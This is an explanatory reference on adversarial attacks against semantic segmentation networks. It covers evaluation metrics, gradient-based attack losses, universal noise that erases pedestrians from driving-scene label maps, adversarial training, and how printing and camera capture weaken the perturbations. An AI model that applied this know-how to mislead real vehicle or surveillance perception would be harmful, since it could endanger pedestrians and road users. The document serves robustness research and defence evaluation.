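# Adversarial attacks on semantic segmentation after printing and camera capture

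## What does it mean for an attack on a segmentation network to survive the camera?

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image one class label, such as road, car or pedestrian. Automated driving, robotics, medical imaging and surveillance use it, usually through a neural network. An attacker can make such a network mislabel pixels with an adversarial perturbation, a computed change to the input that can be too faint for a person to notice.

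Researchers mostly test these attacks by changing the image file directly. Someone trying to mislead a car's camera from the pavement cannot do that and must instead print a pattern and display it where the camera will capture it. Daylight, distance, the lens and the sensor then affect how the pattern appears in the image. The attack survives the camera if the network mislabels pixels in the captured image that it would otherwise have labelled correctly, and mislabels more of them than it would with a meaningless printed sheet of the same size. This comparison is easy to forget, but without it, errors that any printed sheet would cause could be mistaken for the effect of the attack.

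### From pixels to labels

A network that classifies whole images ends in layers that combine information from all positions and discard the positions. In *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016) kept the positions by treating those layers as convolutions, which are filters that slide over the image, so that the network produces a grid of scores instead of a single list. For the PASCAL VOC benchmark, a collection of photographs, each cell of the grid holds 21 scores, one for each of 20 kinds of object and one for background. The grid is coarse because the network shrinks the image by a factor of up to 32. Further layers interpolate the scores back to full size, and connections from earlier, finer layers sharpen the outlines. Each score depends on a region of the input several hundred pixels across, called the receptive field, so a change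 in one place can in principle alter labels some distance away.

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, write the last step compactly. Let x be an image of H × W pixels and let the network f return, for each pixel i and each class j, a probability f_ij(x). The label of pixel i is the class with the highest probability:

label_i(x) = argmax_j f_ij(x)

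A segmentation network labels every pixel, which makes about two million labels for a 1024 × 2048 frame from Cityscapes, a benchmark of urban driving scenes. Each label records only the highest-scoring class. With two classes, a pixel at 51% road gets the same label as a pixel at 99% road, so an attacker only has to raise the wrong class's score slightly above the right one's. When the margin is that small, a little blur or a shift in colour may be enough to restore the original label.

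### What the attacker changes

Full-image noise is a faint perturbation spread over every pixel. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) uses the common definition, in which the attacker adds a pattern δ to the image, chosen to maximise the network's error without changing any colour value by more than a limit ε. The paper sets ε to 8/255, or eight steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An adversarial patch instead leaves most of the image unchanged and replaces one region with whatever colours the optimisation produces, so anyone can see it.

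Only the patch translates readily into an object. Noise on every pixel of a street scene would require the attacker to repaint everything in view, and Nesti and colleagues set it aside as infeasible in the real world, whereas a patch can go on a billboard or a road sign. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, put the difference in terms of access: noise presupposes an attacker who can modify the image after capture, while a printed decal modifies the scene. (It is possible to print a whole noisy picture and photograph the sheet, and that is a useful experiment on what the chain does to noise. It isn't an attack on a street.)

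A printed pattern also has to work across many video frames, because a car approaching a billboard records it many times a second, each time a little larger and at a slightly different angle. The attacker therefore needs something close to a universal perturbation, which is one pattern optimised to work on many images. Success also depends on how much the attacker knows about the target network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network and uses its gradients, the derivatives that show which change to each pixel would raise the error. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises the pattern against one network and uses it on another.

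Attacks differ as well in what they are meant to achieve. An untargeted attack, the kind Nesti and colleagues study, raises the error and leaves it open which wrong labels appear. A targeted attack aims at a particular wrong label map. Metzen, Kumar, Brox and Fischer, in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017), separate static targets, where the attacker wants the same fixed label map whatever the image shows, from dynamic ones, which depend on the scene. Their dynamic target is the network's own prediction with the pedestrians taken out. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the recipe for such a target:

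- for a pixel labelled pedestrian, the target is the predicted label of a nearby pixel outside the pedestrian;
- for every other pixel, the target is the label that the network already predicts.

This attack can fail by leaving pedestrians visible or by spoiling the rest of the map, so Metzen and colleagues score the preserved background separately. Random labels across the street could alert downstream software to a problem, but an otherwise normal map with the pedestrians missing would give no sign of one. Patches can also be targeted. *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) describes a patch, optimised on computer-generated images and then printed, that is meant to make the network label a cylinder as a cube.

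How the pattern reaches the network determines what we can conclude from a result. In a digital test, the experimenter overwrites pixels of an existing image, and the network receives the pattern almost exactly as the optimisation produced it. In a simulated test, the pattern first passes through some model of the physical world. Nesti and colleagues attach their patch to a billboard inside CARLA, a driving simulator, which renders the patch as part of the street scene. Shrestha and colleagues pass their decals through a mathematical model of ink, surface and illumination, then paste them onto rendered aerial frames. This also counts as simulation, although the decal is never part of the rendered scene. Only a printed test uses real ink and a real camera. *AdvScene* (2026), which covers how to evaluate patches, lists what a physical patch must withstand: printing, camera capture, changes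 of viewpoint, distance and illumination, and sensor noise. A simulator reproduces only those effects that its programmers modelled, and only as well as they modelled them.

### Counting the wrong pixels

Pixel accuracy, the simplest score, is the fraction of pixels labelled correctly. It can be misleading because classes differ greatly in size. Halmosi and colleagues note that background makes up 74% of the pixels in the PASCAL VOC validation set, so a program that labelled everything background would score 74% without finding any objects.

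Intersection over union (IoU) deals with one class at a time. It divides the pixels that carry the class both in the prediction and in the hand-made reference labels by the pixels that carry it in either. With TP for true positives (pixels rightly given the class), FP for false positives (pixels wrongly given it) and FN for false negatives (pixels of the class that the network missed), the formulas are:

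IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

mIoU = the average of IoU over all classes

IoU includes false positives in its denominator, so a class's score falls when pixels are wrongly assigned to it. *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Architectures for Semantic Segmentation on 2D images* (2019) points out that pixel accuracy does not penalize false positives in this way.

Pixel accuracy and IoU can differ widely for the same attack. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 80 of them road and 20 pedestrian, and a network labels them all correctly. If an attack changes the labels of 15 pedestrian pixels to road, pixel accuracy is still 85%, but the pedestrian IoU falls to 5 / 20 = 0.25. Road keeps its 80 correct pixels and gains 15 false ones, so its IoU is 80 / 95 = 0.84, and the mean of the two classes is about 0.55. If the attack had instead changed 15 road pixels to pedestrian, accuracy would also be 85%, but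 the network would still label every pedestrian pixel correctly.

| | Pixel accuracy | Pedestrian IoU | Road IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 pedestrian pixels become road | 85% | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 15 road pixels become pedestrian | 85% | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

Even mIoU can hide a missed pedestrian if it is averaged over images in the usual way. This method, which Halmosi and colleagues call class-wise, adds up the TP, FP and FN of a class over all images and divides once at the end. The image-wise alternative averages the mIoU of each image. If the example gains a second image with a large pedestrian of 80 pixels and 20 pixels of road, all labelled correctly, the class-wise pedestrian IoU is 85 / 100 and the road IoU 100 / 115, so mIoU is 0.86. The image-wise figure is the average of 0.55 and 1.00, or about 0.77. The class-wise figure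 is higher because the large pedestrian supplies most of the pedestrian pixels. Halmosi and colleagues recommend reporting the image-wise figure as well for this reason, and it matters for printed attacks, where the object at stake may fill only a small part of the frame.

Attack success rate counts whole objects or images, and counts only those that the network handled correctly when clean. Shrestha and colleagues treat a vehicle as attackable if the network finds it in the clean frame with an IoU of at least 0.50. The rate is then:

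attack success rate = attackable objects on which the network fails under attack / all attackable objects

Where no object is attackable, they call the rate undefined rather than zero, because an attack cannot make the network miss a vehicle it had already missed. By their threshold, the first attack on the 100-pixel image succeeds against the pedestrian (0.25) and the second does not (0.57). The threshold makes the rate easy to understand but rather blunt, since an attack that lowers an object's score from 0.95 to 0.52 doesn't count, while one that lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49 counts in full.

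### Why a control patch is needed

Any object stuck to a surface can change a segmentation. It covers whatever was behind it, it adds edges and colours, and it may look like part of something else. A poster of a holiday resort on the same billboard would also alter some labels, and nobody would call the travel agent an attacker. To separate the effect of the optimisation from the effect of mere presence, the experimenter repeats the test with a control patch, an unoptimised pattern of the same size in the same position. Nesti and colleagues use a random pattern. Shrestha and colleagues use the ordinary cargo design from which their optimisation starts, and subtract:

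net attack success = attack success rate with the patch − attack success rate with the control

For mIoU, the subtraction is reversed to control minus patch, because a lower score means more damage. Choosing the control also requires judgement. Random coloured noise is less common on a street than a printed logo and may disturb a network more, which would make the attack look weaker by comparison.

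Some studies exclude the patch's own pixels when they measure an attack's effect. Nesti and colleagues exclude them from the error that their optimisation maximises, so the attack has to change the labels of the surrounding pixels. This rules out the most trivial form of success, but the control is still needed because an ordinary object can also affect the labels around it.

### Measuring what the camera leaves

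The older measure of survival comes from image classification. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced the destruction rate for an experiment in which they printed adversarial images and photographed the sheets. It is the share of successful adversarial images that stop fooling the network after a transformation T, which may be printing and photographing or something as simple as a change of brightness. Let C equal 1 when the network classifies an image correctly and 0 when it doesn't, let X be a clean image and A its adversarial version. Then, summing over all images:

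d = Σ C(X) · [1 − C(A)] · C(T(A)) / Σ C(X) · [1 − C(A)]

The denominator is the number of images that the network gets right when they are clean and wrong when they are attacked. The numerator is the number of those images that it gets right again after the transformation. If 80 attacked images fool the network as files and 30 of them no longer fool it as photographs, d is 30 / 80, or 0.375.

If a printer is so bad that the network misreads every photograph, clean or adversarial, no image is read correctly again, so d is zero and the attack appears to have survived completely. Kurakin and colleagues guard against this by also printing the clean images and reporting the network's accuracy on them. Segmentation also requires a rule for when an image counts as fooled, because a label map is rarely just right or wrong. One criterion that Halmosi and colleagues describe requires 99% of the pixels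 to be wrong, while the IoU threshold of Shrestha and colleagues is much easier to meet. The same photographs could give very different destruction rates under the two.

The retained fraction avoids the yes-or-no decision and builds in the control. It is this reference's own measure, not a standard one from the literature:

retained fraction = (effect of the patch beyond the control, after capture) / (effect of the patch beyond the control, in the digital test)

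A hypothetical example shows why the control matters. Suppose that in the digital test mIoU is 0.80 on clean images, 0.70 with the control and 0.40 with the optimised patch, and that after printing the figures are 0.75, 0.68 and 0.62. The optimised patch lowers mIoU by 0.30 more than the control does in the digital test and by 0.06 more in print, so the retained fraction is 0.06 / 0.30, or 0.20. Comparing each patch with the clean image instead would give 0.13 / 0.40, or about a third. By that method, even if the printed patch had no more effect than the printed control, the attack would seem to keep 0.07 / 0.40, or 17.5%, of its strength.

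The ratio is only meaningful when the numerator and denominator come from the same network, the same scene and a patch that takes up the same share of the frame. Published experiments seldom meet that condition. Nesti and colleagues had to train their networks further on simulator images before they worked acceptably in CARLA, so the network in the simulated street differs somewhat from the one in the digital test. Their simulated billboard patch measures 3.75 by 7.5 metres, while their printed poster measures 1 by 2 metres. Shrestha and colleagues attack segmentation networks in simulation but score their printed decals with an object detector, which draws boxes around vehicles and does not label pixels. Dividing one of these results by another would mix the loss from printing with the effects of a different network, street or size, and these could not be separated afterwards. The ratio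 is also unstable when the digital attack barely beats its control, because the denominator is then so small that a few mislabelled pixels can move the ratio from below zero to above one.

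## How is noise optimised against the label of every pixel?

The basic step in attacks on segmentation networks comes from attacks on image classifiers. Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right class. It is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. All the results in this section are digital.

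### The gradient step

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, repeats one small step many times:

x_(t+1) = clip( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

Here x_t is the image after t steps, y is the correct label and L is the loss. Each step uses only the sign of the gradient ∇L, so every colour value moves up or down by the same amount α. The clip function limits each value's total change from the original to ε and keeps the colours in the valid range. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) starts from the clean image plus random noise and uses α = 0.01 with ε = 8/255, or about 0.03, on a colour scale from 0 to 1. Three or four steps in one direction reach the limit, so most of the iterations go into finding the right direction for each value. In a targeted attack, y is the label that the attacker wants, and the step has a minus sign to reduce the loss.

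A segmentation network has a loss at every pixel, and the simplest adaptation averages them. With N pixels, and p_i for the probability of the right class at pixel i:

L(x, y) = (1/N) · Σ_i −log p_i(x)

PGD runs on this average without further changes, but the average is a poor measure of how many labels are wrong. With a classifier, raising the loss brings the single label closer to flipping, and the attacker can stop once it flips. An average over pixels can keep rising while no more labels change. Suppose there are two classes and p is the probability assigned to the correct one. Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.45 at a correctly labelled pixel flips its label and adds 0.69 to the summed loss. Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.001 at a pixel that is already wrong adds 2.30 but changes no label.

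The gradient has the same bias. With two classes, its size at the network's output is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability given to the correct label, so a pixel at 1% counts 99 times as much as a pixel at 99%. In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) derive bounds that lead to the same conclusion for any number of classes. The bias matters more because the input regions that influence neighbouring labels largely overlap, as Metzen and colleagues point out. The attacker therefore cannot choose the noise for each label separately, and pixels that are already fooled outweigh the rest in determining the noise they share.

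Gu and colleagues tracked the loss from fooled and correctly labelled pixels separately while attacking a PSPNet, a common segmentation network, and found that the fooled pixels made up most of the total. They therefore judge an attack's progress by the share of mislabelled pixels rather than by the loss. Plain PGD eventually succeeds, but slowly. According to Matyasko and colleagues, this slowness misled early researchers into believing that segmentation networks were inherently more robust than classifiers.

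### Which pixels should the attack work on?

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, dropped the fooled pixels from the calculation. Their algorithm, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), first pairs each class at random with a wrong one, so that every dog pixel in an image might have to become a train pixel. At each iteration it finds the set A of pixels that the network still labels correctly and computes:

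r = Σ_(i in A) [ ∇(score of the wrong class at i) − ∇(score of the right class at i) ]

Adding r to the image raises the scores of the wrong labels and lowers the scores of the right ones, for those pixels only. DAG scales r so that no colour value changes by more than 0.5 per iteration, and stops when A is empty or after 200 iterations. It has no fixed ε, but the noise stays faint because each step is small.

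On 736 photographs from PASCAL VOC, DAG lowered the mIoU of a fully convolutional network from 65.49% to 4.09%. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the same noise values into random positions, the mIoU was 65.47%. The shuffled noise serves as a control, as a control patch would, and shows that almost all of the drop comes from how the noise is arranged.

Ignoring the fooled pixels has a cost, however. Gu and colleagues found that some of them return to the correct label after a few iterations, because later changes to the noise undo earlier ones. Their attack, SegPGD, keeps both groups and shifts the weight between them:

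L_t = (1/N) · [ (1 − λ_t) · Σ_(correct) L_i + λ_t · Σ_(fooled) L_i ], with λ_t = (t − 1) / 2T

T is the total number of iterations, and the image update is the same as in PGD. In a run of 100, the fooled pixels have weight 0 in the first iteration, 0.25 just past halfway and 0.495 in the last, by which time the two groups count almost equally. Gu and colleagues also tried fixed weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the rising schedule reduced mIoU further. (Nesti and colleagues use a similar split when they optimise a patch.)

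Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, object to the hard line between correct and fooled. A pixel that slips from 51% to 49% in the right class has hardly changed, yet in the first iteration of SegPGD its weight would drop from 1 to 0. Such jumps can make the direction of the update swing back and forth. CosPGD multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the vector P_i of predicted class probabilities and the correct answer, which comes to:

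w_i = p_i / ‖P_i‖

With two classes, the same slip from 51% to 49% moves this weight only from 0.72 to 0.69.

Agnihotri and colleagues attacked DeepLabV3, another widely used network, on PASCAL VOC with ε of about 8/255. After 100 iterations, PGD had reduced mIoU to 6.79%, SegPGD to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost zero. Their example images suggest that PGD and SegPGD leave a few per cent because they tend to cover a picture with one label that already occurs in it, so the region where that label is true stays correct. CosPGD changes the predicted labels in that region too.

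These percentages are hard to compare between papers. For plain PGD with the same architecture, dataset, ε, step size and number of iterations, Gu and colleagues report 2.85% and Agnihotri and colleagues report 6.79%. That gap is about as large as the improvement from PGD to SegPGD, and may come from differences in how the two groups trained and tested the network.

Matyasko and colleagues compare six losses more fairly, running each for 300 iterations with the same step-size rule on 21 combinations of network, dataset and noise limit. Their attack, TsallisPGD, multiplies each pixel's gradient by p^(1−q), where p is the probability the network gives the correct class, and raises q from −2 to 1 during the run. At first this gives most weight to pixels that the network confidently classifies correctly, and by the end it is the same as plain cross-entropy. The table shows how much weight each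 attack gives a pixel when there are two classes.

| Probability of the right class | PGD | SegPGD, first iteration | SegPGD, halfway | CosPGD | TsallisPGD, start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

TsallisPGD had the best average rank on mIoU, 1.57 out of six, followed by CosPGD at 2.57 and SegPGD at 3.52. Plain cross-entropy came last at 5.86. Replacing plain cross-entropy brings the largest gain, and the choice of replacement matters much less. On one defended network at ε = 12/255, plain cross-entropy reduced mIoU to 23.2%, while SegPGD reduced it to 11.6%, CosPGD to 12.6% and TsallisPGD to 9.7%.

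One result in this comparison seems to conflict with the case for SegPGD. Masked cross-entropy, a loss from Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, leaves out the fooled pixels, much as DAG does. Gu and colleagues had found that this works badly, yet here it ranked well ahead of SegPGD (2.76 on mIoU). The most likely reason is the optimiser. Matyasko and colleagues adapt the step size as the attack proceeds, and smaller steps late in the run would disturb fewer of the pixels already fooled. Researchers also disagree on the order in which to attack pixels. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, reverse the order used by TsallisPGD, starting with low-confidence pixels and spreading to more confident ones. They too report a stronger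 attack than their predecessors.

Plain cross-entropy keeps optimising the noise against pixels that are already fooled, which may be useful when an attack has to pass through a camera. If an attack ignores a pixel once its label flips, the wrong class can be left only narrowly ahead, and a small disturbance may then restore the right one. The pixels that flipped back when Gu and colleagues ignored them support this explanation. It is still an inference, because the comparisons above rank the losses by digital damage and do not measure how far each wrong label is from flipping back.

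### Hiding pedestrians and forcing a false scene

The first targeted attacks on segmentation appeared in 2017 and used the unweighted average of the loss over all pixels. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) tried to erase every person from the label map of a street scene. They trained a fully convolutional network on Cityscapes images reduced to 1024 × 512 pixels, where it reached an IoU of 55.5%. Their target for each image was the network's own prediction with the people removed. They then changed the image's pixel values towards that target in steps of one unit on the 0 to 255 scale.

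Fischer and colleagues made a new noise pattern for every image. At an ε of about 10, the noise hid over 85% of the person pixels and preserved over 97% of the background. When they removed the noise everywhere except on the people, it still hid most of the person pixels, so the part on the people mattered most. They left open whether such examples would work in the physical world.

The same four researchers, this time with Metzen as first author, replaced the separate patterns with a universal one. Their reason was partly physical. Whoever places a pattern in a street has to finish it before knowing what the camera will see, so the pattern cannot depend on the image. The update averages the gradient over m training images, x_1 to x_m, each with its own target map y_k:

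Ξ_(n+1) = clip( Ξ_n − α · sign( (1/m) · Σ_k ∇L(x_k + Ξ_n, y_k) ) )

Ξ is the single noise pattern, and the clip function keeps it within ε. In a targeted attack, the cross-entropy loss continues to fall as the network becomes more confident about pixels that already have the desired label. This can work against changing the pixels that do not have it yet, so Metzen and colleagues set a pixel's loss to zero once the network assigned it the desired label with more than 75% confidence.

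In the first experiment, the target was a single fixed street scene. Metzen and colleagues optimised the noise on 2,975 Cityscapes images and tested it on separate validation images. The share of pixels that took the target scene's label was 60.9% at ε = 2, 91.0% at ε = 10 and 96.3% at ε = 20. The noise looks a little like the target scene, with mostly horizontal and vertical edges where buildings and fences should appear. Metzen and colleagues suggest that such an attack would suit a fixed surveillance camera, where the segmentation would keep showing an empty shop during a burglary.

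The second experiment aimed to remove pedestrians and leave the rest of the map unchanged. Pedestrians cover few pixels, so the background dominated the unweighted loss, and the resulting noise preserved 96% of the background but hid only 41% of the pedestrian pixels. With a weight of 0.9999 on the pedestrian pixels and 0.0001 on the others, the noise hid 92% of the pedestrian pixels and preserved 86% of the background. Patterns made separately for each image achieved both aims almost perfectly, so the damage to the background results from using one pattern for every image.

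The fixed-scene noise also lowered the IoU of a PSPNet, which Metzen and colleagues had not used to create the noise, from 75.8% to 8.8% on Cityscapes. But the PSPNet's map overlapped the false scene by only 9.5%, so the noise did not produce the errors that the attacker had chosen.

A universal pattern meets only one of the conditions for physical use. Metzen and colleagues state that their method does not directly allow a physical attack, because the attacker must control the digital image precisely. The pattern covers the whole frame, and each of its values must align with the intended pixel.

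### Defended networks under stronger attacks

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it to label the attacked images correctly. Published defences once seemed reasonably effective. Gu and colleagues trained a PSPNet on Cityscapes with SegPGD and reported an mIoU of 23.13% under a 100-iteration PGD attack, compared with 0.27% for a network with standard training.

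Halmosi and colleagues retested such networks in 2024. They ran ten attacks on every image with ε = 8/255 and kept the most damaging one for each. The ten included DAG, two of their own attacks that use Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size, and attacks using four losses from Croce and colleagues.

| Network and dataset | Attacked images in training | Class-wise mIoU, clean → attacked | Image-wise mIoU, clean → attacked |
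|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, Cityscapes, standard training | none | 66.28% → 0.00% | 52.57% → 0.00% |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes, DDC-AT (an earlier defence) | half | 63.90% → 0.01% | 50.97% → 0.01% |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes, trained with SegPGD | half | 59.71% → 0.01% | 47.27% → 0.01% |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes, trained with SegPGD | all | 31.19% → 20.29% | 32.41% → 22.67% |
| UPerNet, PASCAL VOC, from Croce and colleagues | all | 72.09% → 32.79% | 74.07% → 13.20% |

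Networks trained on half clean and half attacked images had no robustness left. Halmosi and colleagues trained the SegPGD networks themselves because the originals were not public, and they processed the test images differently from the published procedure. When they followed that procedure, they reproduced the published values, so errors in their retrained networks are unlikely to explain the result. A PSPNet trained only on attacked images kept some robustness but lost about half its class-wise score on clean images.

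The network from Croce and colleagues, which started from adversarially trained layers, looks like the exception only on class-wise mIoU. It is nearly as accurate as a standard network on clean images and keeps a class-wise mIoU of 32.79% under attack, but its image-wise mIoU falls from 74.07% to 13.20%. Large objects dominate the class-wise score, and Halmosi and colleagues infer that the network has learned to segment them robustly at the expense of small ones. In their example, the attacks leave much of a large bird in the predicted segmentation but remove a small one completely.

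Their results also show how easily a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. A DeepLabV3 with the DDC-AT defence scored 49.63% image-wise on clean images and 45.29% under one version of DAG, but only 0.64% under one of the Adam attacks. Against the DeepLabV3 trained entirely on SegPGD images, the strongest single attack used plain cross-entropy with Adam, and it beat all four losses from Croce and colleagues. A good optimiser can evidently make up for a simple loss, so the ranking by Matyasko and colleagues does not settle which loss to use.

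Older defences have also performed poorly in newer evaluations. In 2022, Gu and colleagues reported that a PSPNet with the DDC-AT defence kept 12.97% mIoU on Cityscapes at ε = 8/255. In the 2026 tests by Matyasko and colleagues, a PSPNet with the same defence kept about 2% or less under four of the six attacks at ε = 1/255. For a PSPNet with standard training, an ε of 0.25/255 reduced pixel accuracy from 95.3% to 6.5%. Noise that small is a quarter of one step on the scale of 0 to 255, so it would be lost to rounding in an ordinary image file, before the image was printed.

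The training method of Croce and colleagues gives better protection. A UPerNet trained this way scored 75.2% mIoU on clean PASCAL VOC images. Under TsallisPGD, it scored 64.7% at ε = 4/255, 39.0% at 8/255 and 9.7% at 12/255. Defended networks can therefore withstand some noise, but only within a fairly narrow range of strengths.

*SegPAR* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't need gradients. It changes only a few pixels and relies on the labels that the network returns. Adversarial training helped substantially against this attack on Cityscapes but only marginally on PASCAL VOC. Image resolution may be part of the reason, according to the paper, because a larger image gives the attacker more places to search.

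Claims of robustness that rest on one or two attacks deserve suspicion after the Szeged results. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a robustness benchmark, uses both SegPGD and CosPGD, which is better than plain PGD but still far fewer than ten attacks. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that SegFormer networks trained on images with altered textures dropped to about 80% of their clean accuracy and then hardly changed as the noise grew. A plateau like this may mean that the attack failed to find more damaging noise, because a larger ε allows every change that a smaller one does and, at the extreme, lets the attacker replace the whole picture.

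*SegTrans* (2025) tested noise that the attacker had optimised on other networks. This noise kept the mIoU of a DeepLabV3+ below 40% even after adversarial training. A separate test added increasing amounts of random noise to the attacked images to see whether it would disrupt the pattern. Their mIoU barely changed, while the mIoU of clean images fell. A camera sensor also adds random noise, but a printer and a lens alter an image in many other ways.

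## What do printing and photographing do to the noise?

Full-image noise consists of small differences between neighboring pixels. To reach a network through a camera, they must pass through the print-and-capture chain, which is everything between the image file and the pixels the network receives: printer, paper, light, distance, lens, sensor and image processing. Some steps change the look of a picture a great deal but have little effect on the noise, while a blur too slight to notice can remove most of it.

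### Printer, paper and light

A printer can reproduce only a limited set of colours, called its printable gamut, and it replaces any colour outside that set with one on its edge. Two neighbouring pixels that differ slightly in the file may then print as the same colour, which removes the difference the noise made between them. This affects strongly coloured areas most.

Shrestha and colleagues measured how colours changed with one printer and one material. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, straightened the scan using four markers and compared each printed colour with the requested one. They measured the differences with CIEDE2000, a formula that scales colour differences by how visible they are. A value of about 1 is close to the smallest difference a person can notice. The median error was 14.4, and one colour in twenty had an error above 24.9. The printed colours were also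 duller, with mean chroma (distance from grey) falling by about 46%, from 60.1 to 32.7.

For comparison, adding 8 to all three colour values of a mid-grey pixel, as noise with ε = 8/255 might do, produces a CIEDE2000 difference of about 3. The printer's typical error is almost five times as large. That does not necessarily ruin the noise, because an error that shifts neighbouring pixels by the same amount preserves the difference between them. The loss of chroma is more of a problem, because nearly halving every colour's distance from grey also weakens the colour differences between neighbouring pixels, although differences in lightness may survive. The chart has only uniform areas of colour, so it cannot show how printing affects a pattern that changes from pixel to pixel.

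The effect of printing on the noise depends partly on halftoning. A laser printer has only a few toners and usually makes intermediate shades by varying how many dots it places in an area. Suppose a picture 300 pixels wide is printed three inches wide at 600 dots per inch. Each pixel then gets a square of 6 × 6 dots. If a dot can only be on or off, a change of 8/255 in one toner amounts to about one dot in 36. Smaller changes may be lost in rounding, and the dots add a fine texture unrelated to the attack.

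Lighting does less damage to the noise because it usually changes slowly across a sheet. A shadow darkens neighbouring pixels by nearly the same factor, which weakens the noise and the picture together. Glare from glossy paper is worse because it adds white light to the image. Where the glare drives the sensor to its maximum value, the differences between pixels disappear.

### Distance, lens and sensor

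A flat sheet photographed at an angle appears as a distorted rectangle, so the noise pixels no longer line up with the sensor pixels, and each recorded pixel mixes several noise pixels. In a laboratory test, software can straighten the photograph, but this mixes the pixels again. The lens also spreads every point of light over its neighbours. Noise that alternates from pixel to pixel cancels out first, while a pattern that keeps the same sign over a wider area largely survives. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023), a survey of attacks on aerial and satellite images, also says that cameras have trouble capturing differences between neighbouring pixels.

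Distance makes this much worse. Shrestha and colleagues give a formula for a square decal with R texels (the pixels of the printed design) along a side of s metres. If one image pixel covers g metres of the scene, the number of texels along the side of that pixel is:

ρ = R · g / s

The decal made by Shrestha and colleagues is 2 m wide with 256 texels on a side, and each pixel of the aerial image covers 0.056 m, so ρ, the number of texels per pixel along one side, is 256 × 0.056 / 2, or 7.17. The decal is about 36 pixels wide in the image, and each pixel averages about 51 texels (7.17 squared). If every texel carried independent noise of plus or minus 8 steps, the average would typically be about 1.1 steps, which is little more than rounding error. Recording one light stripe and one dark one takes at least two pixels, so the camera cannot record a repeating pattern finer than about 11 cm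 on the vehicle. The researchers blur the design during the optimisation so that the attack cannot depend on detail that the camera would lose.

The formula holds for any flat print, and it shows how much better the noise survives in a close-up. If a picture 300 pixels wide fills 900 pixels of a photograph, ρ is one third. Each noise pixel then covers several sensor pixels, so the sensor averages away almost none of the noise.

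The camera's software makes further changes after the exposure. JPEG compression represents each small block of the image as a sum of coarse and fine patterns and usually rounds the fine ones more heavily, so it damages faint, fine noise most. Many networks also require an image of a fixed size. Shrinking the photograph to fit averages pixels again, and enlarging it stretches the noise into a coarser pattern than the one the attacker optimised.

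### The test with a printer and a phone

Kurakin and colleagues sent noise through the whole chain in 2016, and their experiment is still the baseline for noise on paper. The network was Inception v3, which classifies whole photographs. They made the noise in three ways, with ε set to 2, 4, 8 or 16 on the scale of 0 to 255:

- The fast method takes a single step, X + ε · sign(∇L), and moves every colour value by the full ε wherever the gradient is not zero.
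- The basic iterative method is PGD without the random start, with 20 steps of one unit at ε = 16.
- The least-likely class method takes the same small steps towards the class that the network considers least likely for the clean picture, such as an aeroplane for a dog.

Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial pictures in pairs on an office printer at 600 dots per inch and photographed the pages with a phone. They held the phone by hand and did not control light, angle or distance, because they wanted the small variations that might destroy the noise. They worked in ordinary indoor light and pointed the phone almost straight at the page, so they did not test extreme conditions. Software then located QR codes in the corners of each page, straightened the photograph and cut out the pictures. When the software missed a QR code, they discarded the whole photograph, which usually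 removed 3% to 6% of the pictures.

For each method and each ε, the test used 102 random pictures and 102 selected ones. The selected pictures were ones the network classified correctly when clean and misclassified with at least 80% confidence when the noise was added. The table gives the destruction rate, which is the share of successful attacks that failed once the pictures were photographed.

| ε | Fast: random / selected | Basic iterative: random / selected | Least-likely class: random / selected |
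|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% / 5.1% | 40.4% / 60.0% | 72.2% / 87.5% |
| 8 | 33.3% / 14.6% | 52.1% / 64.7% | 86.3% / 88.9% |
| 4 | 46.7% / 32.4% | 52.4% / 77.5% | 90.3% / 91.9% |
| 2 | 61.1% / 49.5% | 71.7% / 80.8% | 82.1% / 93.1% |

Stronger noise generally survived better, as expected. More surprisingly, the attack that worked best on the files worked worst on the photographs. For random pictures at ε = 16, the network's accuracy under the least-likely class method was 1.0% on the files and 60.0% on the photographs. It was 28.4% and 49.0% under the basic iterative method, and 36.3% and 36.4% under the fast method.

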